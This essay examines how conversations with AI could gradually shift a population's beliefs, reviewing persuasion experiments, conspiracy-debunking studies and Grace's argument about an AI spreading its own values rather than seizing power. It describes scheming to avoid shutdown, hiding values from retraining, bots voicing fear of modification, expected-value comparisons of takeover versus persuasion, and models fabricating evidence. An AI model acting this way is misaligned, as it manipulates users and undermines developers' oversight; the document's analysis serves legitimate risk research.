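# How conversation with AI could gradually change what populations believe

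## What it would take for conversations to change a population

Conversational AI systems such as ChatGPT and Claude answer questions, give advice and discuss almost any subject in ordinary language. ChatGPT alone had 700 million weekly users, up from 200 million a year earlier, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the evidence on AI risks. Some conversations turn to politics, morality or the future of AI, and experiments have found that these can change people's views.

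Suppose a person chooses to talk with an AI, finds its arguments reasonable and leaves with a slightly different opinion, and perhaps nobody deceived her. If millions of others do the same, year after year, could their society end up decades later with beliefs and values that its present members would reject? And could that be a catastrophe, even though every conversation was voluntary?

Whether conversations with AI change what a population believes depends on how far one conversation moves a person, how long the change lasts, and how it spreads to people who never had the conversation. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) argues that because billions of people increasingly rely on chatbots, even subtle effects can build up into large changes over time. This can happen only if the effects last and push beliefs in the same direction. *Lies, Damned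 Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (Jones and Bergen, 2024), a review of research on persuasion by language models, raises the possibility that AI-written arguments for both sides of a question cancel out.

### Persuasion, manipulation and the willing listener

Here, persuasion means changing someone's belief or attitude through communication, whether the reasons given are good or bad. Manipulation means influencing people by deceiving them or bypassing their judgement, so a lie that changes someone's mind is both. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, uses "persuasion" only for giving reasons that the listener can inspect and reject. El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, use it more broadly, to cover both manipulation and "rational persuasion" (facts, sound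 reasons, trustworthy evidence).

Neither word has to imply a plan by the AI or its makers. In *Artificial Influence*, Burtell and Woodside (2023) define AI persuasion as a process by which AI systems alter their users' beliefs, and they deliberately leave out intent. One of their examples is Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer who became convinced in 2022 that the company's language model LaMDA was sentient, though Google did not intend to convince him of this.

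Clear cases of manipulation are easy to find, but it is hard to say where manipulation begins. El-Sayed and colleagues describe a fitness coach who cites proven health benefits and shames the client's body in the same session. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) mentions evidence that patients more often choose an operation when told that 90% survive it than when told that 10% die, though both statements are true and mean the same thing. Philosophers have tried to define manipulation as influence that bypasses reason, as trickery, and as pressure, but each definition misses something. Defining it as trickery, for instance, leaves out nagging and peer pressure, which hide nothing from the person being influenced. Some philosophers have concluded that no definition will cover all the cases.

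This matters a good deal when the listener is willing. People often seek out persuasion, from coaches and teachers among others. The usual moral objection to influencing someone is that it subverts her ability to decide for herself, but this has little force against honest arguments that she asked to hear. If a population changed its mind entirely through such conversations, it might do so without anyone having done wrong in any of them.

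*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes harm in the process, which is present whenever someone tries to subvert another person's reasoning, from harm in the outcome, which depends on what the person ends up believing or doing. Honest persuasion avoids the first kind of harm but can still cause the second. In an example from El-Sayed and colleagues, someone follows good advice to give a child a nutritious meal, with no way of knowing that the child is allergic to one of the ingredients. True statements can also mislead when they cover only one side of an issue. A single speaker who does this will mislead a few people, who will probably hear the other side from somebody else. If an AI system leaves out the same facts in millions of conversations, it is harder for other people to fill the gap.

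How often a model used manipulative techniques also did not consistently predict how successfully it changed beliefs and behaviour in nine studies by Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind. The studies had 10,101 participants in the US, the UK and India.

### How experiments measure a change of mind

Most of the evidence comes from one basic design, used, for example, in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026). Participants first rated their agreement with a statement about UK policy on a scale from 0 to 100. They then had a randomly assigned text conversation, either with an AI or a human who argued for the statement or, as a control, with an AI about a non-political topic. The persuasive conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes. Afterwards everyone rated the statement again.

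Random assignment makes the groups alike on average at the start. The control conversation accounts for changes that would have happened anyway, such as people giving a different number merely because someone asked them twice. The effect is the difference between the groups at the end, measured in points on the 0–100 agreement scale, which papers often call "percentage points". Its meaning therefore depends on what the control group does. Akbulut and colleagues gave theirs a set of information cards that already favoured one side, so their experiment measured what conversation added to one-sided reading. A 10-point effect there would be a stronger result than a 10-point effect measured against small talk.

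An invented example shows what the number can hide. Two hundred people all rate the statement "Drivers should pay to enter the city centre" at 40, mildly against. Half of them talk with an AI that argues for the charge and half with an AI that chats about gardening. Afterwards the gardening group still averages 40 and the other group averages 50, which makes an effect of 10 points. But an average of 50 can come about in very different ways:

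| What happened to the 100 people who heard the arguments | Average afterwards | People now above 50 |
|---|---|---|
| All 100 moved from 40 to 50 | 50 | 0 |
| 80 stayed at 40; 20 moved from 40 to 90 | 50 | 20 |
| 60 rose to 60; 20 stayed at 40; 20 fell to 30 | 50 | 60 |

In a referendum, the same average shift of 10 points could gain no votes, twenty votes or a majority. Some people in the last row even moved away from the argument, which the average doesn't show. Where people start also matters. If many are just below the midpoint, a small shift creates a new majority, but in a society split between people at 10 and people at 90, the same shift changes few votes.

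Simon likens a shift of about 10 points to walking into a bar mildly opposed to beer and walking out lukewarm about it, still preferring wine. That fairly describes the top row, but experiments also find people who change sides. Hackenburg and colleagues found that among participants who initially opposed the statement they were to discuss, 48% of those who talked with the AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24–34% of those who talked with human persuaders, depending on the group. Some of the people who switched were presumably near the midpoint already and needed to move only slightly. Still, an average shift isn't always a small, harmless drift by everyone.

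A new rating may not lead to new behaviour. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) compared eight persuasion strategies and found no detectable correlation between how much each one changed attitudes and how much it changed behaviour, such as signing a petition. Supplying information about the issue was among the best strategies for changing attitudes and the worst for changing behaviour.

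The effects of conversation would also have to last. Researchers measure durability by contacting the same people again later and calculating retention, the share of the immediate attitude change that they can still measure. Hackenburg and colleagues did this five to ten months after the conversation and found that 14% of the AI's effect remained. Follow-ups this long are rare. *Talk2AI* (2026), which followed 770 Italian adults through four rounds of conversation, criticizes research in the field for often treating attitude change as a single end-point.

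With these quantities one can do a crude sum for a whole population:

average shift in the population = share of people reached × points per conversation × retention

If half of all adults had one conversation, each conversation moved them 10 points, and 14% of that shift lasted, the lasting shift across all adults would be only 0.5 × 10 × 0.14 = 0.7 points. Even this may be too high, because researchers pay people in laboratory studies to sit through the conversation. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that outside the laboratory it takes money and effort to get content in front of anyone, people have more to lose by being wrong, and they hear competing views.

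However, the calculation assumes that each person has only one conversation, that they are adults who already have an opinion, and that people don't influence one another. A large shift would require at least one of these assumptions to be false.

### Three routes from the individual to the population

The most direct way AI conversations could shift a population's average view is by changing the minds of living people. Social scientists call this within-cohort change, where a cohort is the people born in the same span of years. It requires that the effect of each conversation last, or that new conversations renew it before it fades. The effects must also lean in a common direction, or they will cancel out. A common direction might come from a government or company that wants one, from similar training across the most popular systems, or from AI systems that openly argue for their own values.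 *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) imagines a world in which people's beliefs depend almost entirely on which AI systems they talk with most.

A population's views can change without everyone talking to an AI, because people also pick up views from friends, teachers and laws, and tend to conform to what they think others believe. Burtell and Woodside write that persuasion has usually had to spread from person to person, and that a technology able to persuade millions directly could change mass opinion in a short time.

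A population's average view can also change without anyone changing their mind, as older people die and younger people with different views take their place. This is called cohort replacement. Conversations with AI could contribute to it by shaping opinions during the impressionable years, the period from adolescence to the mid-twenties when political and moral attitudes are thought to be most open to change. A sixteen-year-old who forms her first opinion about animal rights while talking with an AI has no earlier opinion to return to, so the decay that experimenters see in adults may be a poor guide to how her opinion will change. The standard experiment is also poorly suited to detecting the effect, because it compares ratings from before and after a conversation, and she has no settled opinion beforehand. If nearly everyone her age grows up with similar systems, there is no control group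 either. This kind of change is slow because it depends on one generation replacing another.

The last way conversations could change a population is by changing whom people believe. A source has epistemic authority when people accept what it says without checking it. Most people grant this authority to doctors, encyclopedias and certain friends, and would struggle to get by otherwise. Someone might ask an AI about a rash, then a tax form, then a war, get a good answer each time, and eventually stop looking elsewhere. None of her opinion ratings would have changed, but her views on subjects that haven't come up yet would now depend on what the AI tells her. Jones and Bergen think that people who come to treat language models as assistants, colleagues or romantic partners might defer to the models in this way, which would profoundly affect what information reaches them and how they judge it.

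It isn't clear how much of this is already going on. The main evidence against it comes from conversations in which an AI argues people out of conspiracy theories. According to *Just the Facts* (2026), belief fell when the AI relied on evidence and reasoned rebuttal, not when it built rapport, and people with low trust in AI also changed their minds substantially. An earlier experiment it cites found similar effects when participants believed they were talking with a human expert. So these people were not simply deferring to AI, though they may have been deferring partly to authority in general. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025) points the other way. It reports that conversations with an AI lowered belief in false claims but built no lasting skill at telling true claims from false ones, so people would need the AI again for the next claim.

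### Why a slow change could be a catastrophe, or moral progress

Successionism, an extreme example, is the view that it would be good or acceptable for AI to replace humanity. Most people would presumably reject it if someone proposed it as a policy today. But a society could come to accept it through a series of smaller claims: that some AI systems have interests, that the law should protect those interests, that AI systems make fairer decisions than officials do, and that the human species as such is not special. Each of these is at least arguable, and some may be true. However, people judge each claim by the views they hold when they meet it, and the earlier claims have already changed those views, so nobody gets to compare the end with the beginning and vote on it.

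That alone would not make the change a catastrophe, since societies often adopt bad ideas and later drop them. It would be a catastrophe if it led to lock-in, a state in which ordinary argument and experience can no longer revise a society's beliefs or values. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025) proposes that false beliefs could become locked in because language models learn from what people write, people learn from the models, and each round of this loop strengthens confidence in whatever both already hold. In a large collection of real chatbot conversations, the variety of concepts in users' messages dropped suddenly after the release of new GPT versions and stayed down. This fits the hypothesis, but a loss of variety does not show that people are converging on false beliefs.

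*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gives a different reason why change could be irreversible. It argues that humanity could lose control of its future through incremental changes, without any AI system making a coordinated grab for power. Even the most abhorrent regimes in history needed people to work, fight and administer. That gave people some influence over them, and regimes that failed to meet basic human needs eventually collapsed. If AI takes over the work, people lose that influence. The argument is mostly about jobs, institutions and culture rather than one-to-one persuasion, and the paper does not measure the effect. But it implies that a population that comes to believe it should hand its institutions to AI systems, and does so, may later change its mind and no longer have the influence to reverse the decision.

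The three routes can spread good ideas as well as bad ones, however. An AI that talks someone out of a conspiracy theory uses the same means as one that talks her into a false belief, and young people who form their first opinions in conversation with a well-informed and patient partner might end up wiser than their parents. Much of what people now regard as moral progress also happened gradually, and would have appalled many of those alive when it began. *The AI Risk Spectrum* describes a hypothetical in which AI systems were trained in the 1960s, with the moral defects of that time built in and few people seeing a problem. The example is a warning against lock-in, but it applies equally to a society that protects its present opinions from every argument an AI might make. So even if today's public would reject some future belief, that does not by itself show that the belief is mistaken.

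So far, there is only weak evidence that the truth has an advantage that would make a long series of open conversations tend towards it. Hackenburg and colleagues found that the number of checkable claims in a conversation accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect between their experimental conditions, while the number of accurate claims accounted for only 75%. Participants whose partner had made more false claims were barely more likely to feel lied to. If listeners cannot filter out the errors, the job of keeping persuasive AI accurate falls mainly to its developers and deployers, as Hackenburg and colleagues conclude.

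## An AI that argues for its values instead of seizing power

If an AI had values of its own and promoted them in its conversations, many conversations could push in the same direction. Most writing about dangerous AI describes a more dramatic scenario, which researchers call scheming, in which an AI wants something people would not approve of and pretends to share their values so that they won't notice and shut it down. It waits until nobody can stop it and then takes control.

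In *Partial value takeover without world takeover*, Katja Grace (2024) questions whether an AI would do well to wait. Grace, who works at the research group AI Impacts, published the short blog post in April 2024 and described it as "just a thought". It is still worth examining closely because the AI she describes doesn't have to conquer, or even deceive, anyone.

### Grace's argument

What people want changes a great deal. Grace allows that humans may have the same deep values in every time and place, but their surface wants have shifted from opera and delicate etiquette to rock'n'roll, and from eleven children to cushions that look like cats. An AI with unusual tastes could therefore get more of what it wants by changing what people want on the surface. In a series of essays on value change, Nora Ammann defends the stronger claim that human values are malleable. She argues that malleable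 values explain better than fixed ones how real people reason about what to do.

An AI can also spread its values in ordinary ways, such as writing about them or making videos. If it talks to billions of people a day, it can bring the values up directly, imply that elites hold them, or take them for granted. Grace imagines an AI that wants things near the letter X to have red vertical stripes. The AI could design a flag with that pattern and attach it to a cause likely to catch on, or coin a slang word for things that happen near red stripes.

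In Grace's view, a person who likes something weird is better off writing a blog post about it than saying nothing and trying to become powerful. She guesses that the same is true of any AI that is at least as powerful as she is but not powerful enough to take over the world. Such an AI doesn't need to win completely, since control of 1% of the world might be worth something like 1% of the future.

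If Grace is right, scheming is less likely than many researchers fear, and an AI with strange values will be easier to spot. But powerful attempts to change human values could also begin long before any AI can take over, and at worst people could lose everything they care about. Grace isn't sure that an AI changing human values would be bad. For example, if an AI gradually altered the symbols people use to communicate to satisfy some obscure urge of its own, and people could still communicate as well as before, the AI would benefit without harming anyone.

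The first premise does not establish the rest. Nobody planned the decline of the moustache, and the fact that tastes change does not show that any one speaker can choose how they change. Persuasion experiments provide part of the missing evidence, because in them an AI moves people towards a position that the researchers chose beforehand. But the experiments test one statement at a time, and most of the effect fades within months.

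The post also barely discusses slow change across generations. It mentions that the same person born in different eras might admire glory or humility, but doesn't discuss young people replacing old ones. It also doesn't address whether it matters that the listeners are willing. People choose to read a blog post, but when their AI takes a value for granted, they may not realize that there is anything to disagree with. The post's only point about authority is that an AI could imply that elites share its values. Readers' replies to the post are mostly about retraining, trade and how soon AI will become far more powerful.

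So an argument that AI could transform a society over generations also needs an account of cohort replacement and of why people would keep trusting the AI, neither of which Grace provides.

### Two earlier warnings

Other writers had already worried about persuasive AI without assuming that the AI had goals of its own. *Persuasion Tools* (Kokotajlo, 2020) considers what people would do with such systems. It lists tools for analysing an audience, feeds that select what people read, chatbots, and "coaches" that advise a human on how to win someone over. Kokotajlo imagines a tool that has learned from millions of conversations how to prepare listeners for an argument. It gets them to question their views on machine consciousness, then changes the subject. When the case for machine rights comes up a week later, half of them agree with it, rather than the tenth who would have agreed without the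 preparation. The numbers are made up, but the example shows how a conversation that seems to have changed nothing could affect a later one.

Kokotajlo expects people to use persuasion tools on themselves as well as on their opponents, which would make ideologies both harder to leave and better at spreading. He doesn't expect this alone to cause a disaster. The tools would probably improve gradually, defences would improve too, and society's ability to reason together would get somewhat worse. Still, he gave a 5% chance that the problem was more important than AI alignment, which means getting AI systems to pursue what people intend. A society that reasons worse also handles its other problems worse. Kokotajlo's essay from the month before, *The date of AI Takeover* (2020), argued that the date to watch is the one after which people can no longer reduce the risk from AI. That date could come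 well before any takeover, for instance if persuasion tools split society into entrenched factions that cannot take the risk seriously.

The most detailed early treatment is *Risks from AI persuasion*, which Beth Barnes published in 2021 and based heavily on Carl Shulman's ideas. Barnes describes three systems and what each would have to achieve with about half of its users.

| System | What it achieves with about half of its users | Probability |
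|---|---|---|
| Highly competent persuader | They know that it may lie and show them fake videos, but after talking to it they trust it more than other sources for at least the next few days | 15% |
| Companion | After some months they are emotionally attached to it, and it affects their opinions as much as a charismatic, opinionated partner would, in whatever direction its controller chooses | 30% |
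| Assistant | They ask it rather than their friends about things they can't check, let it filter their information, and can't easily switch to another product | 30% |

Each of these probabilities is the chance that such a system becomes technically possible, with about $100 million of work on top of general progress in AI, at least a year before AI can carry out long-term strategic plans. They aren't the chances that AI will mislead half the population. Barnes included the time limit because an AI that can plan strategically over months would pose larger dangers, and persuasion would be just one of its tools. She calls the numbers "very made-up".

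There are good reasons to doubt that conversation with AI would change many people's beliefs. Short attempts at political persuasion have had a poor record, and only about 5% of Americans switched party leaning between 2011 and 2017. Evolution should also have made people hard to manipulate, since people whom strangers could easily persuade would have fared badly. But friends and partners do seem to influence people, and an AI can spend far more time with each listener than most human persuaders can. It could also practice on paid participants. At $20 an hour, $100 million would pay for about 30 million ten-minute conversations.

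Barnes also points out that a persuader can succeed without permanently changing anyone's mind in one conversation, as long as it makes people trust it enough to come back before the effect wears off. This is probably the best reply to the objection that the effect fades in some experiments.

### Which of Barnes's conditions hold now

One of her reasons for doubt was that there were no clear examples of easy, scalable ways to influence people. About five years later, that reason looks much weaker, because short text conversations with AI are now such an example, and they are more persuasive than conversations with expert human persuaders. She had treated what the most charismatic humans can do, given plenty of time and information about their target, as a lower bound on what is possible. Short conversations don't show whether AI could influence someone as much as a spouse could over ten years.

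Of the three systems, the assistant is the closest to existing. Many of ChatGPT's hundreds of millions of users ask it questions whose answers they can't easily check. They started doing this well over a year before any AI could do 90% of a chief executive's job, which is Barnes's example of long-term planning. This is roughly the order of events she required. But heavy use doesn't show that half of users trust an assistant more than their friends, or that they let it decide what news they see. Even in her pessimistic scenario, assistants that people trust more than their friends on technical and "big picture" questions arrive only after ten years, around 2031.

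AI companions also exist, and some people are clearly attached to them. Barnes noted in 2021 that some users of the companion app Replika seemed to think it was sentient and warned each other to close it properly so that it would not suffer. But these are only the users who bonded with it, and her definition requires a companion to work on about half of the people who try it. The definition also requires an effect on their opinions, which attachment alone doesn't demonstrate.

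A highly competent AI persuader is still hypothetical. Standard experiments measure how much people agree with a statement, while Barnes's test is whether they would still turn to a source after being warned that it may be lying. Someone could shift 20 points on a policy question and still prefer to get her news elsewhere.

Barnes estimated that the part of the persuasion threat that is separate from alignment was "maybe 10x smaller" than the threat from standard alignment failure, in which AI systems pursue goals that their makers did not intend. She adds that persuasion on the scale of a whole society might also play a significant part in a quarter of the scenarios that resemble alignment failure. If the risk of alignment failure were 10%, the separate persuasion problem would add about 1 percentage point, and persuasion would also matter in about 2.5 of the original 10. Grace's AI belongs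 mostly with the alignment failures that involve persuasion, since nobody meant to give it the values it has.

### Would competing persuaders cancel out?

People already live among advertisers, preachers and politicians who want to change their minds. If there are many AI systems with different values, and people use AI to argue back, perhaps all this persuasion will leave the population's beliefs about the same.

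For that to happen, the opposing sides need similar reach as well as similar skill. Suppose one AI talks to 60% of adults and moves each of them 2 points towards some view, while an equally persuasive rival talks to 20% and moves each of them 2 points away. The population average still moves 0.6 × 2 − 0.2 × 2 = 0.8 points towards the view. Kokotajlo expected this kind of imbalance because large ideologies have more money and data to build persuasion tools, and those tools improve with use.

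Values can also differ without being opposed. If one AI promotes red stripes and another promotes green circles, neither undoes the other's work, and people may end up with both. The two compete for attention, but they may crowd out something humans cared about that no AI was promoting, rather than each other.

Opposing arguments can also cancel out only if someone makes them. Some people will always argue each side on taxes or immigration, but hardly anyone campaigns against red stripes, and few people have a firm opinion on, say, how much weight an AI's preferences should get in a dispute. The most popular AI systems might even favor the same side on such questions. Cancelling out is most plausible for questions that people already fight about, and an AI with unusual values would probably change more minds on other questions.

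Even where the opposing effects cancel on average, society may still have changed. If a hundred people begin at 50 on a scale of agreement, and one AI moves half of them to 70 while its rival moves the other half to 30, the average is still 50, but the group has split into two camps. Barnes's worst case includes ideological groups that are completely isolated from each other.

Competition protects people from the strangest values. One reader of Kokotajlo's post doubted that anyone could talk humanity into maximizing paperclips, a stock example of a pointless goal, because persuaders with more appealing values would beat them. Commercial training has a similar effect. According to Barnes, a system that learns from simple customer feedback will tend to tell people what they want to hear, which leaves it little room to argue for its own values. So an AI's values would need to be fairly attractive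 to spread. That rules out many bad outcomes but not all of them, since many terrible ideas in history have also been attractive.

### Would developers retrain it?

A more serious objection is that an AI which openly promotes odd values invites correction. If a company's assistant kept steering conversations towards red stripes, users would complain and the company would retrain it. There is a precedent of sorts. Barnes mentions two chatbots in China, XiaoBing and BabyQ, whose operators withdrew them in 2017 and changed them so that they would stop saying negative things about the Communist Party. (Those operators were protecting a government from criticism, so correction doesn't always make an AI more truthful.)

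A reply to Grace's post argues that if people keep retraining or replacing any AI that shows unwanted motives, the ones that survive with such motives will be those that hid them. Misaligned systems would then tend to have either almost no power or a great deal, and the middle course Grace describes would be rare. Training against unwanted persuasion might also leave forms of it that are harder to notice.

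This seems right for an AI that campaigns. It is less clear for one that takes its values for granted, because a developer has to notice a pattern across millions of conversations and then decide it is a fault. If the developer shares the value, or users like it, nobody may want to remove it. Developers also can't retrain copies of a model that other people have downloaded and run. By the time developers act, the public may be on the AI's side. In one of Barnes's scenarios, companies fight off regulation by having companion bots say to their users that they are afraid of being modified or shut down.

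Another reader asked why an AI would have to choose between arguing for its values and seizing power. It could promote its values as far as it safely can while preparing to take over once it is able. Admirers might help it do so by supplying money and protection. If so, Grace's hope that open persuasion would make scheming less likely does not follow from her argument. An AI that speaks frankly about some of its values may then be hiding others.

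The argument that AI could persuade people over generations also requires decades in which AI is persuasive and widely used but has not yet decided the outcome by other means, such as seizing power. One reader, who in 2024 thought superintelligence (AI far more capable than humans) had about an even chance of arriving by 2027, doubted that slow persuasion would have time to matter. On that view, an AI caught after influencing millions of customers might even do some good as a warning.

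### When is a partial gain worth more than a gamble?

Grace gives no detailed calculation, but a simple example illustrates her comparison. Suppose that an AI which hides and waits has a 2% chance of getting everything it wants, and that one which argues openly has a 50% chance of shaping 10% of the future. If getting everything has a value of 1, waiting is worth 0.02 and arguing is worth 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05, which is two and a half times as much. Waiting would be better only if the chance of a successful takeover were above 5%.

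The result depends heavily on assumptions that those numbers leave out:

| What changes | Value of waiting | Value of arguing |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| The chance of takeover rises to 8% | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Only 14% of the influence lasts | 0.02 | 0.007 |
| Developers undo the influence in 7 cases out of 10 | 0.02 | 0.015 |
| A partial gain is worth much less than its share (the share squared) | 0.02 | 0.005 |
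| A partial gain is worth much more than its share (its square root) | 0.02 | 0.16 |

The 14% is the retention that Hackenburg and colleagues measured, used here as a stand-in because nobody knows how much of a change in values would last for centuries. With the starting numbers, arguing remains the better option as long as at least 40% of the influence lasts. Grace acknowledges that in a long contest between different values, an AI that holds 1% of the world could end up with nothing or everything, and she doesn't know whether its chance of getting everything is above or below 1%.

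The last two rows concern what the AI wants, because its persuasiveness alone doesn't determine whether it should gamble on seizing power. If it wants some red stripes in the world, the first few are worth the most to it, so a modest but likely gain is very attractive. If it wants every object in the universe to be striped and cares little about anything less, it should gamble.

The AI might also be able to do both. Suppose that arguing openly doesn't change the AI's 2% chance of taking over, and that the AI still gets the value of its arguments if the takeover fails. Trying both is then worth 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.05 = 0.069, which is better than either alone.

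All of this assumes an AI that chooses its actions for their effects on the world. *A framework for thinking about AI power seeking* lists this among the conditions for the standard story of AI takeover. Grace's alternative requires it too, because an AI that didn't care how the future went would have no reason to prefer 10% of it to nothing. But an AI could shift a population's values without choosing its actions this way. If training leaves it with a slant, it will repeat that slant in every conversation, whether or not doing so serves a goal.

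### If values drift anyway, why is this drift worse?

Grace's examples raise the question of why, if our descendants will disagree with us anyway, we should mind that an AI had a part in it.

People who adopt a new value normally have to live with it, but an AI that argues for one does not. This seems to explain what is new about AI persuasion better than the reach of a few powerful speakers, since churches and states also influenced whole populations. Parents who have eleven children learn what raising them is like, and some tell their friends. An AI can recommend large families indefinitely without raising any children. Families would still learn from experience, but this correction would weaken if they also relied on the AI to tell them what their experience meant, or why their neighbours seemed unhappy.

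Ordinary drift in beliefs also has no particular endpoint, and later generations often return to earlier beliefs. An AI that wanted a certain result could keep pushing for it even after achieving it.

How much this matters depends on what the AI values. In a comment under Grace's post, a reader, OscarD, pointed out that red stripes are rather benign, since an AI satisfied with a lot of them could coexist with people who wanted other things. He was more worried about values that leave no room for any others, such as wanting all humans to spend all their time making stripes. People could give up almost nothing to satisfy an AI that only wanted a lot of stripes, and they might never need to settle whether it had persuaded them fairly. An AI with the all-consuming values could not be satisfied until people had given up everything else, and it would have a strong reason to keep their children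 from reconsidering.

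## Conversations about conspiracy theories

Grace's argument assumes that an AI could win people over to views they would at first find strange. Conspiracy theories are a useful test of this because psychologists long thought that arguments hardly ever change believers' minds. The usual explanation was that such theories meet psychological needs, which evidence against the theories does not address. For example, the psychologist Thomas Costello said in the Los Angeles Times' *Why AI is better than humans at talking people out of their conspiracy theory beliefs* (2024) that it can feel better to believe in an all-controlling secret society than to believe that "entropy and chaos rule".

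Costello and two colleagues, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand, suspected that believers had simply never heard a good answer to their particular reasons. Each believer has a slightly different version of a theory, and a sceptical friend who has never come across the argument about jet fuel can't reply to it. Researchers had the same problem because their corrections mostly had to be fixed texts, as Dollman (2025) notes in *Debunkbot Analysis*. A language model can respond to whatever the believer brings up.

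### The 2024 experiment

*Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024) tested whether conversation with an AI could weaken conspiracy beliefs among Americans who held at least one. Each participant described a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence that had convinced them. GPT-4 Turbo, then OpenAI's most advanced model, summarized the theory, and the participant rated their belief in it from 0 to 100. About 60% of participants, chosen at random, then discussed the theory with the model, which had instructions to talk them out of it. The others talked with it about something unrelated. The discussions had three rounds and took 8.4 minutes on average.

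One participant thought planes could not have brought down the twin towers because burning jet fuel isn't hot enough to melt steel. The model replied that the fuel can reach 1,832°F (1,000°C), which is hot enough for steel to lose its strength and a building to collapse.

Belief in the theory fell by about 20%. The figure is relative, so someone who started at 80 and moved by the average amount would end at 64, still a believer. About one in four participants disavowed the theory, according to MIT Sloan's *Can AI talk us out of conspiracy theories?* (2024), though the Los Angeles Times says only that they became uncertain. The researchers contacted participants in the first of their two experiments again after ten days and two months, and the effect had not shrunk. Effects in experiments on political opinions have mostly faded faster. According to Bittel's *DebunkBot Uses AI to Make Belief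 In Conspiracy Theories Crumble*, Costello had expected an effect only a quarter or a fifth as large and rechecked all the data.

The conversations also lowered belief in conspiracy theories that nobody had mentioned. Participants became more willing to argue against conspiracy theories and to unfollow people who promote them online. Across a population, this spillover could matter as much as the main effect, because a conversation about one claim can change how someone judges other claims.

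Psychological needs may still play a part, since belief weakened less among people who said the theory was central to their worldview, and most participants did not give up their belief. But the result is hard to reconcile with the view that evidence makes no difference, particularly since *Just the Facts* later traced the effect to the evidence rather than to rapport. A professional fact-checker rated 99.2% of the model's claims true, 0.8% misleading and none false, according to Scimex's *EXPERT REACTION*.

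The published data contained mistakes. In 2026 the editors of *Science*, which had published the paper, issued an expression of concern, a notice that warns readers while the editors look into a problem. Phelan's *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* explains that the researchers had applied their screening rules inconsistently and that a coding error had added stray rows to the public dataset. The paper originally reported 2,190 participants. Costello, Pennycook and Rand released corrected data in September 2026 that include 2,044 believers with complete ratings, and they still report a fall in belief of about 20% and an effect after two months. Some outside support comes from the political scientist Brendan Nyhan, who says in Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories* that he and his students reproduced the results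 in two independent experiments.

Later work extended the method to harder cases. ADL's *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories* describes an experiment with 1,224 US adults who endorsed such theories, some of which are centuries old. One group discussed their belief with the model Claude 3.5 Sonnet, another discussed working from home with it, and a third only read that their belief was a dangerous conspiracy theory. Belief fell substantially in the first group compared with the other two. People in the first group who were initially unfavourable towards Jews also became more favourable, so a conversation about facts can change attitudes towards a group of people.

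Costello, Rand and others also tried the method on conspiracy theories about the attempted assassination of Donald Trump in July 2024 and the killing of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025, within days of each event. The model had little established evidence to draw on, and belief fell by only about 7 points compared with a control group. But the conversation was still roughly five to seven times as effective as a sheet of 15 sourced facts, according to New Atlas' *Purpose-built chatbot debunks conspiracy theories*. After a second attempt on Trump's life two months later, participants who had talked with the model had about half the odds of expecting a cover-up. A similar follow-up to the Kirk experiment was inconclusive.

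### The same method in reverse

All these models had instructions to argue against conspiracy theories. If people change their minds because they hear a lot of specific evidence, a model that invents evidence might persuade them just as well.

*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 3,996 Americans. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and had to rate their belief in it between 25 and 75 to take part. A model was then randomly assigned to argue for or against the theory. In every experiment except the third, its instructions allowed it to make up evidence. Participants knew they were talking with an AI, and the consent form warned them that what they read might be inaccurate.

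The first experiment used a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o from which the researchers had removed nearly all safeguards. The second used the ordinary version, which turned out to be just as willing to argue for conspiracy theories and did so in 97% of cases. The third added an instruction to use only accurate claims. The fourth compared newer models from four companies. The table covers the models that mostly did as they were told:

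| Model | Change in belief when it argued for the theory (points) | Change when it argued against (points) | Share of its claims for the theory that were false |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 | 26.5% |
| GPT-4o, ordinary version | +11.9 | −12.9 | 22.8% |
| GPT-4o, told to use only accurate claims | +4.6 | −11.0 | 5.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 | 40.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 | 88.6% |
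| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 | 82.1% |

In the first two experiments, a single conversation could raise people's belief in a conspiracy theory about as much as it could lower it, and the small differences could easily be chance. Both effects also spread to other conspiracy theories.

When arguing for a conspiracy theory, Gemini made false claims about twice as often as Claude, yet it persuaded people less. Three models are too few to prove much, but making more false claims does not seem to make a model more persuasive.

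One participant began the second experiment 49% confident in the "chemtrails" theory, which says that the government puts chemicals in the white trails behind aircraft to control people's behaviour. GPT-4o agreed with him and supplied fabricated evidence. By the end he was 99% confident and was writing about standing up to the people in power. His case is extreme, but it wasn't unreasonable for someone who was unsure to change his mind after hearing what sounded like evidence.

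He could hardly have checked that evidence during the conversation. Conversations with the ordinary GPT-4o contained an average of about 13 checkable claims relevant to the theory and typically lasted less than six minutes, which is roughly one claim every 27 seconds. The same openness to reasons that can lead a believer out of a conspiracy theory can also lead a doubter into one if the reasons are false.

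Participants also had little sense that anything was wrong. In the first experiment, they rated the model that argued for the theory as more collaborative and informative than the one that argued against it, and about equally unbiased. Trust in AI rose in both groups, by 0.52 on a seven-point scale after the misleading conversations and 0.37 after the others. That gap is small and reverses when all four experiments are pooled, so it is safer to conclude that participants didn't penalize the AI for misleading them than that they rewarded it. They may have been accepting partly because they had picked theories they found half plausible, so the misleading model was agreeing with them while the other had to contradict them.

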